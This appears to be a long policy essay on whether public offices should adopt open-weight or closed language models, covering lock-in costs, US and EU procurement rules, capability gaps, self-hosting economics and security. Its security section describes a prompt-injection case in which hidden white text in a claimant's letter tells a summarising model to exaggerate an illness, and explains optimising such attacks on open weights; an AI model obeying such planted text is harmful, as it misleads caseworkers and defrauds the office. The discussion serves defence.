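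A large ministry could probably get much of the benefit from a closed supplier by insisting on white-box access for an auditor it chooses, a model version whose hash the auditor records, and the right to publish the results. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that such access is impossible after letting METR in. A small benefits office can't make those demands, but open weights would spare it the negotiation. The office would still have to find competent auditors, and even the specialists in the sandbagging contest got four of five models wrong after spending 160 hours on them.

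## Vendor lock-in and procurement rules

An office that can't get its supplier to fix a faulty model will want to change suppliers. The model is only one of the things it will have to replace, and often not the most expensive, but the argument for open weights depends on switching being expensive with a closed model and much cheaper with an open one.

A customer is locked in when switching would cost more than it would gain. Most of the cost comes at once, while the gain arrives over several years, so the customer discounts the later years, counting a euro saved in three years' time as worth a little less than a euro today. Let S be the cost of switching, g the yearly gain from leaving, r the yearly discount rate and T the number of years the gain lasts. The customer is locked in when:

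S > g/(1 + r) + g/(1 + r)² + … + g/(1 + r)^T

The gain could be a lower price, better summaries, or freedom from a supplier's conditions, if the office can quantify that freedom.

### Where the costs build up

The costs start with the chips, because most AI software runs on Nvidia's. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford study by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), reports that moving to a rival such as AMD or Intel can mean extensive rewriting of code. A ministry that buys its own machines will notice this cost, though an office that rents its computing may never do so.

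The cloud is a bigger problem. *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that nearly every British public body depends on the large American cloud companies. The office can copy its case files to another provider fairly easily, but it also has to rebuild the logins, backups and access rules around them, and get the new arrangement through a security review.

Serving software loads a model's weights, queues requests and returns answers. Some programs are free and others come with a paid subscription. Switching between them is often easy because many suppliers accept requests in the same format, but an office that relied on one supplier's special features would have to rewrite some of its own code.

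Two models with the same scores on general tests can still treat a case file differently. One might mention every medical letter and the other only the latest. Before changing models, an office therefore has to run old cases through the new one and have caseworkers check the results.

The office will probably also have to rewrite its prompts, the standing instructions that tell the model what a summary should contain, because staff will have worded them to suit the current model. If the office has fine-tuned a closed model, it can't take that version with it, since the changes are in weights that the developer keeps. It can train another model on the few thousand summaries it used as examples, but it has to pay for the training and testing again.

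An office that switches suppliers also has to rebuild any applications that run on the old supplier's platform, such as the links to the payment system and the screen where a caseworker reads the summary. This was part of the reason the Pentagon took months to replace Claude.

Finally, staff learn one supplier's tools and forget how to manage without them. Think Digital Partners' *A decade after breaking up big IT* (2025) quotes Chad Bond of Zaizi, which works on government technology, who thinks Britain broke the hold of the few big contractors that used to run its computer systems but became dependent on cloud companies and on "internal capability that was never built up". Zaizi would presumably benefit if the government bought from more suppliers, but in 2026 a parliamentary committee reached a similar view of the skills shortage.

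### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. A benefits office pays its supplier €400,000 a year to run the whole summarising service. A rival offers equally good summaries for €280,000 a year over the next four years. At a discount rate of 4%, the annual saving of €120,000 is worth about €436,000 today.

In the first column of the table, the office uses a closed model that the rival can't offer, so changing suppliers also means changing models. In the second column, the office uses an open-weight model and owns its fine-tuned version, and the rival can run the same files.

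| Cost of leaving | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and serving software: adapting code | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Cloud: moving files, new security review | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Model: testing on old cases | €80,000 | €10,000 |
| Prompts: rewriting and checking | €40,000 | €0 |
| Fine-tuned version: training it again | €70,000 | €0 |
| Applications: rebuilding screens and links | €120,000 | €120,000 |
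| Staff: retraining | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| **Total** | **€560,000** | **€380,000** |

With the closed model, leaving the vendor would cost the office €560,000 and gain it €436,000, so it stays. With the open-weight model, it leaves and is about €56,000 better off.

The current supplier can make the same calculation. If leaving costs €560,000, the supplier can charge up to about €154,000 a year more than the rival before the office has a reason to switch. With the open-weight model, the limit is about €105,000 a year. Instead of charging more, the supplier could use the same advantage to demand conditions such as an end to outside audits.

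Open weights remove €180,000 of the cost in this example, a little under a third. They don't reduce the cloud, application or retraining costs. If the supplier had built the applications on a proprietary platform, and rebuilding them cost €200,000 instead of €120,000, the office with the open-weight model would face a bill of €460,000 and be locked in too.

The lower total also applies only to an office that already uses an open model. An office with a closed model has to pay the €560,000 to switch to any other model, but its next switch will be cheaper if it chooses an open one.

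Open weights mainly make it cheaper for a public office to change the company that runs its model. They help much less when the office wants to change the model itself, because it has to test the new model, rewrite the prompts and repeat the fine-tuning whether the weights are open or closed. Most offices will want to change models every year or two while models are improving this fast.

### What governments have bought

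In Britain, the trade publication Computer Weekly reported that ten of the Cabinet Office's eleven AI tools depend on models from American companies. The government has withheld its plans for keeping the tools running if a model becomes unavailable.

The figure shows dependence, but it doesn't show whether the Cabinet Office is locked in. A tool that sends text to an American model and displays the answer might work with another model after a week of testing, but one that relies on years of fine-tuning and special links might not. Outsiders could better tell these cases apart if they saw the continuity plans. There may be good security reasons to keep some details secret, but the government could publish the expected time for each replacement without helping an attacker much.

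The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) lists vendor lock-in as one of four barriers to better digital government. The committee says the public sector depends on a few large companies, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and finds the government "worryingly comfortable with this". None of those three mainly develops language models, so open weights alone would do little to reduce the lock-in that worries the committee.

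Buying heavily from a few AI companies may also make them harder to regulate. News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*, an archived Guardian article about a set of AI tools for civil servants, quotes a critic who argued that the government can't regulate these companies effectively while "baking them into its inner workings". High switching costs would worsen this problem, because the government would have more to lose from a dispute with its supplier.

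A product that Palantir launched for American agencies in June 2026 shows how an open model can end up inside a closed system. It uses Nemotron, a family of open models from Nvidia. Edwards (2026), in *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*, describes how the product combines these models with four of Palantir's own:

- Foundry, which brings an organisation's data together;
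- Ontology, which links that data to real things, such as a claimant or a payment;
- AIP, which connects AI models to the data;
- Apollo, which installs and updates software.

Nvidia's own enterprise software serves the models. The product also records how staff use it and uses those records to train the models further for the agency's particular work.

Palantir promises that agencies will keep control of their data and models and be able to take their data elsewhere, which is better than what many closed services offer. If the benefits office bought the product and left after three years, it could download Nemotron again and take the fine-tuned weights if the contract included them. But it would still have to rebuild the connections that Palantir's software had provided between the model and its case records, leaving it in much the same position as the office with the €460,000 bill.

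The platform also matters for the other channels of capture. A supplier that decides when updates are installed can change an open model as quietly as a closed one. To get the protection of open weights, an agency has to control the updates and keep its own copy of the version it tested.

Meinhardt and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. They studied products, usually labelled "sovereign", that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments that want more control over their AI. They counted 25 countries where Nvidia has led or supported the building of "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, and 18 partnerships under OpenAI's programme for governments. They concluded that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate," dependence on the companies.

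In France, Thales controls a company that runs a cloud on Google's technology, and a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini does the same with Microsoft's. Both clouds are meant to keep data out of reach of American legal demands. A benefits office that moved to one of them would gain legal protection, but it would still write its applications for Google's or Microsoft's tools, so moving those applications to another provider would cost about as much as before.

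Nvidia offers countries more control than the other vendors do, because it provides open models along with the hardware. OpenAI's government customers can adapt its models but can't inspect or independently retrain them. However, a country that takes Nvidia's chips, cloud, serving software and models together may find it harder to leave Nvidia than one that takes only the chips. Smaller companies around the world sell local alternatives, but most of these also rely on foreign chips, cloud services or models.

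The study recommends open models to reduce dependence at the model layer, but acknowledges that running them at scale usually still requires proprietary hardware and cloud services. Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers, James Landay, is a consultant to Google. These ties make the researchers' criticism of those companies more convincing. Their advice that governments will have to accept some dependence on American suppliers deserves a little more suspicion, although it is probably right for most countries.

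### What American agencies must put in their contracts

The main American rule on lock-in is a White House budget office memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). It applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts after that date. Agencies must include terms to reduce the risk that switching suppliers "could become cost-prohibitive", a standard close to the test above.

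The terms can vary. In the memorandum's examples, a supplier might have to pass on its knowledge to the agency, make data and models portable, or give the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract. For the benefits office, owning the code for its screens could save part of the €120,000 cost of rebuilding them, which open weights wouldn't reduce. Agencies must also have the right to test a system regularly, using data that the supplier can't see. They are encouraged, but not required, to make suppliers restore the previous version when a new one performs badly.

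A footnote allows agencies to count an open source licence in a bidder's favour, alongside things like good documentation and fair pricing, but doesn't require it. This gives an agency that already wanted an open model a reason it can write into the tender, but an agency that prefers a closed model can meet the requirements in other ways.

The memorandum excludes national security systems and the intelligence agencies, so it wouldn't have covered much of the Pentagon's work with Claude. It also excludes common commercial products with built-in AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. The second exclusion could become a serious gap, because if caseworkers started using a summary button in their office software, the agency might come to depend on a model that nobody had assessed for lock-in.

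The General Services Administration (GSA) has gone further with a standard clause for AI contracts. It released the first draft in March 2026, while the Pentagon was disputing similar wording with Anthropic. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026) describes a requirement that vendors grant the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" use, which would have ruled out exclusions like Anthropic's.

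Such a licence is weaker than a copy of the weights. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the licence would have lasted only as long as the contract. A supplier that ran the model on its own computers could still have switched it off, and the agency would have had to go to court.

The March draft would also have made many open models unusable. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* quotes a ban on foreign AI systems that included "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities". A contractor couldn't have fine-tuned a French model for an American agency, even on American machines and without further contact with the model's developer.

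In June, after industry objected, GSA published a second draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and asked for comments by 3 August. According to Crowell & Moring, the new draft removed the licence for any lawful purpose and limited the government's use of a model to what was "necessary to fulfill" the contract. Contractors no longer had to avoid every foreign component, but they had to "maximize" their use of models from American companies. The draft also stated that contractors did not have to disclose model weights.

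The retreat supports the premise that contracts don't restrain suppliers enough. The American government is about as powerful as a technology customer can be, yet it dropped the demand from its own draft within about three months.

According to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026), the June draft would have given the government ownership of its data and any "custom developments", and required the contractor to delete its copies when the contract ended. If custom developments include fine-tuned models, this right is much more useful with open weights, because the agency could take the whole model to another supplier. With a closed model, it would own changes that work only with weights it has no right to copy. In either case, the agency might lose its version if it forgot to collect it before the contract ended.

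### The objection about open models

The most serious complaint about the June draft was that it could exclude open-source AI. The draft divided the companies behind an AI service into four roles: the developer of the model, the operator that runs it, the integrator that adapts it and the provider that delivers the finished product. It required the main contractor to pass certain duties on to each of them by contract. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that these duties would reach companies that may have no part in the main contract.

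Suppose a contractor downloads an open-weight model and builds the summarising service on it. The model's developer does not know the contractor and never sees a case file. To comply, the contractor would have to persuade the developer to accept duties towards the American government for nothing in return. A large developer might ignore the request, and a university group might have nobody authorised to sign.

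Nvidia warned in August that open publishers couldn't meet the requirements of GSA's AI clause, so the rule would exclude them from government contracts (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The reasoning is sound, even if it suits Nvidia's business. GSA could have avoided the problem by assigning the developer's duties to whoever runs or adapts the model when the developer isn't a party to the contract.

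Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the rule, calling it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform company responsible for models it doesn't control. This objection is fair for closed models, which Palantir can neither inspect nor retrain, but less convincing for open ones. Palantir sells agencies a product for customising Nemotron, an open model, so it can hardly claim to have no influence over how such a model behaves. It could test the weights, change them or pick a different model.

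GSA issued the clause around the end of September as a deviation, which lets an agency depart from the ordinary purchasing regulations before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause incorporated some of the public comments, and *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that it took effect on 19 October. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some objectors were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice. An agency that wants a service built on an open model should settle early who will take responsibility for the developer's duties, since a contractor that is unsure may offer a closed model instead.

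The issued clause has at least one useful protection against changes in a model. Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the clause combines notice of a change with access to the successor model and tests that the buyer runs. A benefits office with those rights could run its old cases through the new version before caseworkers had to rely on it. If the new summaries were worse, the office would at least have time to object or look for another supplier. It would still have to pay for the tests, and notice, unlike open weights, doesn't give it the right to keep the old model forever.

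Zava suggests that private buyers copy the structure of the clause, but acknowledges that they lack GSA's bargaining power. A small country or a city also lacks that power.

### European rules

European law does more to help public bodies leave a cloud provider than to make them choose open models. The EU's 2014 directive on public procurement, which national laws put into effect, generally stops buyers from designing a tender to fit one company's product. A buyer that can't describe what it needs any other way may name a product but must add "or equivalent". A benefits office therefore can't normally ask for a Mistral model by name, but it can ask for a model that it can run on its own machines, fine-tune and move to another host, if the work requires it.

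Italy's Constitutional Court accepted that public bodies may prefer open source software in a 2010 case about a Piedmont regional law. It reasoned that such software is defined by its legal terms, not by a particular technology. Any supplier can offer those terms, including the developer of a closed model.

The Interoperable Europe Act, in force since 2024, favours solutions without restrictive licences, such as open source ones, when they are equivalent in function, total cost, security and other relevant respects. It concerns the standards and shared components that public services use to exchange data across borders, so it would rarely determine which model a benefits office uses to summarise claims. The condition also gives buyers wide discretion to find that the open option isn't equivalent. The European Commission's Open Source Strategy doesn't require a benefits office to buy open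 source software either.

The EU's Data Act is more useful against lock-in, although it isn't about open source. Its rules on changing cloud provider have applied since September 2025. A customer can generally leave on no more than two months' notice, and the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move, or longer if that isn't technically feasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for the switch. This would reduce the €150,000 that the office in the example spends on leaving its cloud, though the office would still have to pay its own staff for their share of the work.

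The Data Act also treats open and closed models differently, probably unintentionally. Customers who switch providers can take their data and any digital assets they have a right to use independently of the old provider. That seems to include an open-weight model under an ordinary open source licence, and would also include a version that a public office had fine-tuned and owned. But providers can keep their trade secrets, so an office that had fine-tuned a provider's closed model could take its training examples but not the fine-tuned model.

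## Running an open model: capability, cost and security

The right to move a model to another host is of little use if the model does the job badly or nobody at the institution can keep it running. An institution that hosts an open model itself usually gives up some capability. It also takes on fixed costs and security work that a supplier would otherwise spread over many customers.

### How far behind the open models are

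Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the leading open models trailed closed ones on 3 December 2026. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

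Other tests give somewhat longer gaps. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a general index, a cyber index and a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published its own comparison on cyber tasks, where it had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

| Test | Open model | Behind by |
|---|---|---|
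| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | Average of the best | 4 months |
| AISI's cyber tests, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture test, September 2026 | Best open models | About 7 months |

A public office will be further behind than this. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. An office that then spent three months testing it and used it for a year would be about 5 months behind when it started using the model and 17 months behind when it stopped. Openness doesn't cause all of that delay, since a careful office also tests closed models before adopting them.

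An office also can't judge from a lag in months whether a model is good enough, and once a model can do a task well, it matters much less that a better one exists. By Raschka's measure, the lag shrank only modestly, from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 at its release in January 2025 to 95 days for Kimi K3 in 2026. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, while Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

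### Which public tasks the gap affects

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) breaks the gap down by type of work, mostly using tests run by the models' own developers. Kimi K3 came first in a contest where software developers vote blind on website code. It scored 88.3 on command-line tasks, just behind OpenAI's best model at 88.8.

Claude Fable 5's largest lead was in professional knowledge work, at 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. A ministry that used the models to write a first draft of an impact assessment would probably notice the difference.

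Long documents are a bigger problem for open models. In a test of finding several facts hidden in a million tokens (words or parts of words) of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. If a page holds about 700 tokens, a hundred-page benefits file has only 70,000. But 1,400 pages of evidence in a commercial court case would come to about a million, and a missed document could decide the outcome.

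Cyber defence is the other public task where open models are seriously behind closed ones. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model in this field when it was released, but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

The capability gap also depends on the office's hardware. Mozilla calculates that the best model for a single server scores ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best for a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. The three-month gap therefore applies only to institutions that can run the largest open models. Smaller models improve quickly, though. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models that fit on a consumer graphics chip matched the best AI systems from a year or less earlier.

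### Germany's KIPITZ

Germany has gone further than most countries in hosting open models for its own officials. ITZBund, the federal government's IT service provider, built KIPITZ, a platform that gives federal ministries and agencies access to language models through one secure interface. The OECD's *AI Plattform "KIPITZ"* (2025) lists the finance ministry and the Chancellery's data lab among the bodies that manage it.

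The government planned to start the platform on Microsoft's Azure cloud in the second quarter of 2024 and move it to ITZBund's own hardware in the long run, according to a government paper published by the freedom-of-information site FragDenStaat (2024). This let officials try the tools early, but it also shows how hard it is, even for a rich country, to buy the machines and hire the staff first.

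Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues (2025), in *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung*, studied the federal government's language model projects for the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS. They found that the models ran mostly on the administration's own hardware and that staff could replace a model with low to medium effort. They saw little danger of blackmail, partly because the tools only assisted officials, so the administration could carry on if the tools failed.

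That last reason may not hold for long. The administration can safely lose the tools because it doesn't yet depend on them, but it will depend on them more as they improve and staff retire. Most of the study's data dates from early 2025.

It also found that the larger systems didn't need outside firms to keep running. But iGuRu's *Germany's own cloud for its own AI* reports that the private contractor SVA manages KIPITZ at ITZBund. If so, the government has avoided depending on a model developer partly by depending on a contractor. That is a better position because another firm could learn to run the same model, but a ministry would still be affected if SVA's engineers left.

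heise online's *Invisible Revolution* describes KIPITZ as closed-source software that uses open models. ITZBund holds the weights, not the ministries that use KIPITZ. For a ministry, KIPITZ therefore works much like a supplier's online service, except that the supplier is another part of the state. This arrangement protects the ministry from a foreign company, but not from a government that wants to change how the model behaves.

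### What the MÖVE benchmark found

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) reports that German officials have often chosen models because of press coverage or the developer's nationality. The researchers work at Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints Germany's passports, and built a benchmark to give public bodies a better basis for choosing. It covers 39 models, including those KIPITZ used in April 2026.

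The models had to summarise documents, answer questions about a text and list a text's main topics, all in German. The documents included EU laws, Swiss court decisions and ministry publications. Some of the material was private, so that developers couldn't have trained their models on it. For summaries, the score combined measures such as factual correctness and closeness in meaning to a reference summary, with 1 being perfect.

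| Task | Best open-weight model | Best proprietary model | Apertus 70B, fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Mistral Large 3: 0.780 | GPT-4o Mini: 0.770 | 0.755 |
| Questions | GPT-OSS 120B: 0.703 | Mistral Large 2.1: 0.704 | 0.697 |
| Topics | Gemma2 9B: 0.671 | GPT-4o: 0.641 | Outside the top ten |

These scores don't show that open models have caught up. The only closed OpenAI models the team tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, date from 2024. On Epoch AI's general index, a version of GPT-4o scores 129, while GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 158. The newest closed models might do much better on MÖVE, or only slightly better because the tasks are fairly easy.

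The second possibility looks likely for summaries. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has under 15 billion parameters and can run on a single good workstation, tied with GPT-4o Mini for second place. Fully open models generally trail badly, but an office that chose the Swiss model Apertus for its open training data would score only 0.025 points below the winner on summaries.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of document. Mistral Small 3.1 came first on two of the four sets of summaries and 27th on the Swiss court decisions. A small Chinese model, Qwen3 4B, came first on one set of short administrative questions, but its factual correctness fell from 0.557 to 0.291 when it had to answer from legal texts of about 5,500 words. A court and a press office should therefore not choose the same model just because it ranks first overall.

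MÖVE also rates how well developers document their models, how much energy the models use, and how they handle party positions and constitutional values. Apertus 70B came first on documentation, with 38 points out of 42.

The team ran models on up to four Nvidia A100 chips and paid for commercial online services when a model needed more. It presumably used such a service for Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. An agency that picks the top-scoring model from the table may find that it can't run the model on its own hardware.

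None of the three tasks is quite the benefits office's, so it would still have to test the winner on old case files.

### Albert and other French projects

France tried earlier than Germany to give an open model to staff who advise the public. In April 2024 the prime minister, Gabriel Attal, presented Albert, an assistant for staff at France Services, the local offices that help people with government paperwork. The state's digital directorate built it on open-weight models. By the end of 2025 Albert had not reached all of these staff. Albert API spread more easily. It lets other public bodies connect their own software to open models that the state hosts.

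Bayes Impact's *Sovereign AI for public services* describes how the non-profit runs mid-sized models from Google and Mistral for public bodies that can't send citizens' data to an outside cloud. The non-profit names the employment agency France Travail and the Paris hospitals as users of its platform. It says such models "hold their own" at answering questions from approved documents and filling in forms. It also found that a mid-sized model took instructions so literally that it exposed design flaws in its own tools, which larger models had worked around. An office that moves from a closed model to a smaller open one should expect to repair some of its own software.

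### When self-hosting pays

Self-hosting replaces a price per token with a large fixed cost. Let F be the fixed cost per year of machines and staff, p the price that a service charges per million tokens, and c the office's own running cost per million tokens, mostly electricity. The service costs p for each million tokens and self-hosting costs F plus c for each million, so self-hosting is cheaper when the yearly volume in millions of tokens is above:

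F/(p − c)

The figures for the benefits office are assumptions. A server with eight chips costs €300,000 and lasts five years, which is €60,000 a year. One and a half technicians cost €120,000 a year, and space, support and security tests cost another €20,000, so F is €200,000 a year. The closed service charges €5 per million tokens, averaged over input and output tokens.

MÖVE's energy estimates help estimate c. Mistral Large 3 used about 58 watt-hours per summary. For 75,000 summaries a year, that is roughly 4,300 kilowatt-hours, or under €1,100 at €0.25 per kilowatt-hour. The estimate depends on the length of the summary and leaves out the energy used to read a long file, so c is set generously at €0.50.

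The break-even volume is then €200,000/€4.50, or about 44,000 million tokens a year. If each file with its summary takes 80,000 tokens, the office needs only 6,000 million. It would pay €30,000 for the closed model and €203,000 to host its own. (The €400,000 contract in the earlier lock-in example also bought the software around the model and its support.)

Low use is what makes self-hosting expensive. Suppose the server could process 100,000 million tokens a year if it never stopped. The full cost per million tokens is F divided by the volume it actually processes, plus c:

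| Share of capacity used | Situation | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | One benefits office | €33.80 |
| 23% | Busy throughout office hours, idle otherwise | €9.20 |
| 44% | Break-even | About €5 |
| 80% | Busy day and night | €3.00 |

Even a server that is fully busy for eight hours every working day doesn't break even, because it stands idle for more than three quarters of the year. An office can use some of that idle time by preparing the next day's summaries overnight. It could also share the server with other offices, as proposals for shared hosting envisage, and eight offices of this size would be enough to break even. ÖFIT's *Vorstudie* (2025) compared seven language model systems in German federal, state and local government and found that they did largely the same things with similar technology. Running such systems separately risks leaving each with an underused server.

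The same formula gives a rough break-even point for KIPITZ. According to heise online, the platform had a budget of €1.7 million for 2026 and estimated hardware costs of €40 million. If the hardware lasts five years, the total is €9.7 million a year, which may not include all staff costs. At the same prices, KIPITZ would break even at about 2.2 trillion tokens a year, or 27 million case files. A federal administration might reach that if officials used the models all day, but not if they only asked a chatbot occasional questions.

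Self-hosting compares even less well if the office is willing to rent an open model. Mozilla puts the list price of a leading one at 30% of Fable 5's. At €1.50 per million tokens, the break-even volume rises to 200 billion tokens, twice what the server can process, so self-hosting would never pay. The lowest price for a model of roughly GPT-4's quality also fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, halving every seven or eight months, while the cost of a server bought today is fixed for five years. Prices may not keep falling. In August 2026 DeepSeek at least doubled its output price, which would not have affected an office with its own machines.

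Caseworkers' time matters more than any of these prices. A slightly worse model might add a minute of work per file, which at €40 an hour comes to €50,000 a year, more than the whole bill for the closed model. A minute saved per file would be worth as much, and an open model that does the job equally well avoids the extra cost. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) quotes the head of the software company DevRev, who reports "almost the same accuracy and precision" from open and closed models on routine business tasks.

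So a single benefits office would pay about €173,000 a year for independence. An 18-day cut-off like June's would cost it €48,000 in caseworkers' time, probably not enough to justify that expense on its own. The money could be well spent for a court that expects sanctions, or an agency that is not legally allowed to send its files outside.

### Who keeps the attackers out

When a public office runs a model on its own server, the supplier has no access to the model or the office's files, so neither a break-in at the supplier nor a foreign court order against it can expose those files. But the office's server now holds the files, and often a record of every request, which makes it worth attacking.

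The office also has to do the work that a vendor does for a closed service. Mozilla surveyed developers, most of them outside government. Of the roughly 1,400 asked about open models, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge, 24% maintenance and updates, and 22% a lack of specialised support. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Developers also got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Wachsmann and colleagues heard about similar problems from German federal projects, several of which wanted shared AI infrastructure with trained staff.

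Updating the serving software is the most urgent task. It accepts requests over a network and, like any program, can have flaws. In 2024 the security company Wiz found one in Ollama, a popular free program, that let attackers run their own code on the server. The developers fixed it quickly, but weeks later many servers open to the internet were still running the old version.

Attackers can now exploit such a delay much faster. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had taken Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Developers of open serving software publish their fixes in the same way. An office that installs updates once a month would leave a published flaw open for about two weeks on average. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.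 On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Filtering and monitoring are slower work. Somebody has to notice if a caseworker asks for summaries of a neighbour's file, or if the model starts to return text from one claimant's case in another's. The supplier of a closed model can watch for some kinds of misuse across all its customers, but the office may do this job better because only the office knows which caseworker is supposed to open which file.

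Attackers can also study an open model in private. Suppose a claimant hides white text on a white page of a medical letter, instructing the model to describe the illness as severe. This is called hijacking, because the model treats text in a document as an order. An attacker targeting a closed model has to practise on the supplier's service, where the supplier may notice and block the account. If the model is open, the attacker can download the same weights the office uses, try thousands of wordings, and use the weights to calculate which changes work best, so the first attempt the office sees may succeed.

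The advantage is limited. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that defeated the models' safeguards, and many of the same strings also worked on closed models. An attacker also doesn't have the office's fine-tuned version or standing instructions, though an attack on the original model may well work on the office's version too. Publishing the exact model and instructions would let claimants' lawyers test them for bias, but fraudsters could also use them to practise attacks. An office worried about fraud could publish the original model's name and give the rest only to auditors.

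Some models are harder to trick this way than others. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to hijack than the other Chinese open models it had tested. But the office shouldn't rely on the model's resistance alone. If the summarising model can only read one file and write one page, a successful hijack spoils one summary, and a caseworker who checks the original letter will catch it. If the model can also approve payments, the same hidden sentence could immediately cost the office money.

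A large supplier will usually defend its servers better than a benefits office could. It has specialists on duty at night, sees attacks on thousands of customers and can fix a weakness for all of them at once. But it is also a much more attractive target, and a single mistake can expose many governments. For an office with one and a half technicians, the supplier is probably the safer choice against ordinary criminals. An organisation like ITZBund, which already has to protect federal systems whether or not they use AI, has a better chance of matching the supplier's security and can spread the cost over many agencies.

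## Reliance on Chinese and other foreign open models

A public body that runs a model on its own server still depends on whoever trained the model. On 3 December 2026, the best open model came from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the best American one trailed it by nearly three months. A ministry that adopts open weights to avoid depending on one foreign company may therefore end up depending on another, in a country it trusts less.

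This dependence is weaker than the kind it replaces, because Moonshot can't switch off a copy the ministry has already downloaded. It can only decline to publish the next model. How much such a refusal matters depends on what else the ministry could use and on what came with the weights.

### Where national models come from

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed projects outside the United States and China that aim to reduce dependence on foreign AI. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a Consensus Drift essay by one of the index's creators, counts 139 projects as of January 2026, of which 50 build language models. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their method, 17 train a model from scratch, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and 4 do both, so more than half of the 40 rely on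 somebody else's weights.

Those 23 projects name 36 base models between them, since some use several. Meta's Llama accounts for 14, Mistral's models for 7, Google's Gemma for 6, Alibaba's Qwen for 5 and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper for 3. American companies supplied nearly two thirds of them.

By mid-2026 the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). That count is unlikely to reflect the American shutdown of June 2026, which Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says strengthened the case for national AI.

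If Google stopped publishing new versions of Gemma, the base of Ukraine's national model, Ukraine could keep using its current version or use the Ukrainian texts and test questions it has collected to train and test a Mistral model. A country that wants to be able to leave its supplier should probably spend most of its money on such texts and tests, because they can be reused with a new base model.

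Singapore's SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, was the only project in the index with a Qwen base before 2025. One more project used Qwen in each quarter of that year. Two were in Thailand, one was in Uganda and one was in the United Arab Emirates, whose reasoning model K2-Think came out only months after the country announced a huge data centre project with American companies. Consensus Drift calculates that, at this pace, Chinese models could underlie about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027, but it does not consider five uses out of 36 a takeover.

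### Data, slant and hidden behaviour

People who warn against Chinese models often have different dangers in mind, and self-hosting removes only one of them.

If officials use DeepSeek's website, their files go to a company in China, where the authorities may be able to demand them, but hosting the model themselves removes that risk.

A self-hosted model can still give slanted answers, because the slant is in the weights. Suppose an immigration ministry uses a self-hosted Chinese model to summarise asylum claims, and a Uyghur applicant describes two years in a detention camp. If the model has learned to call such camps vocational training centres, it will do so on the ministry's server as readily as on the developer's. The ministry can test for this slant by having the model summarise the same story set in different countries, and can try to train the slant away, but it has to think of the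 right topics to check.

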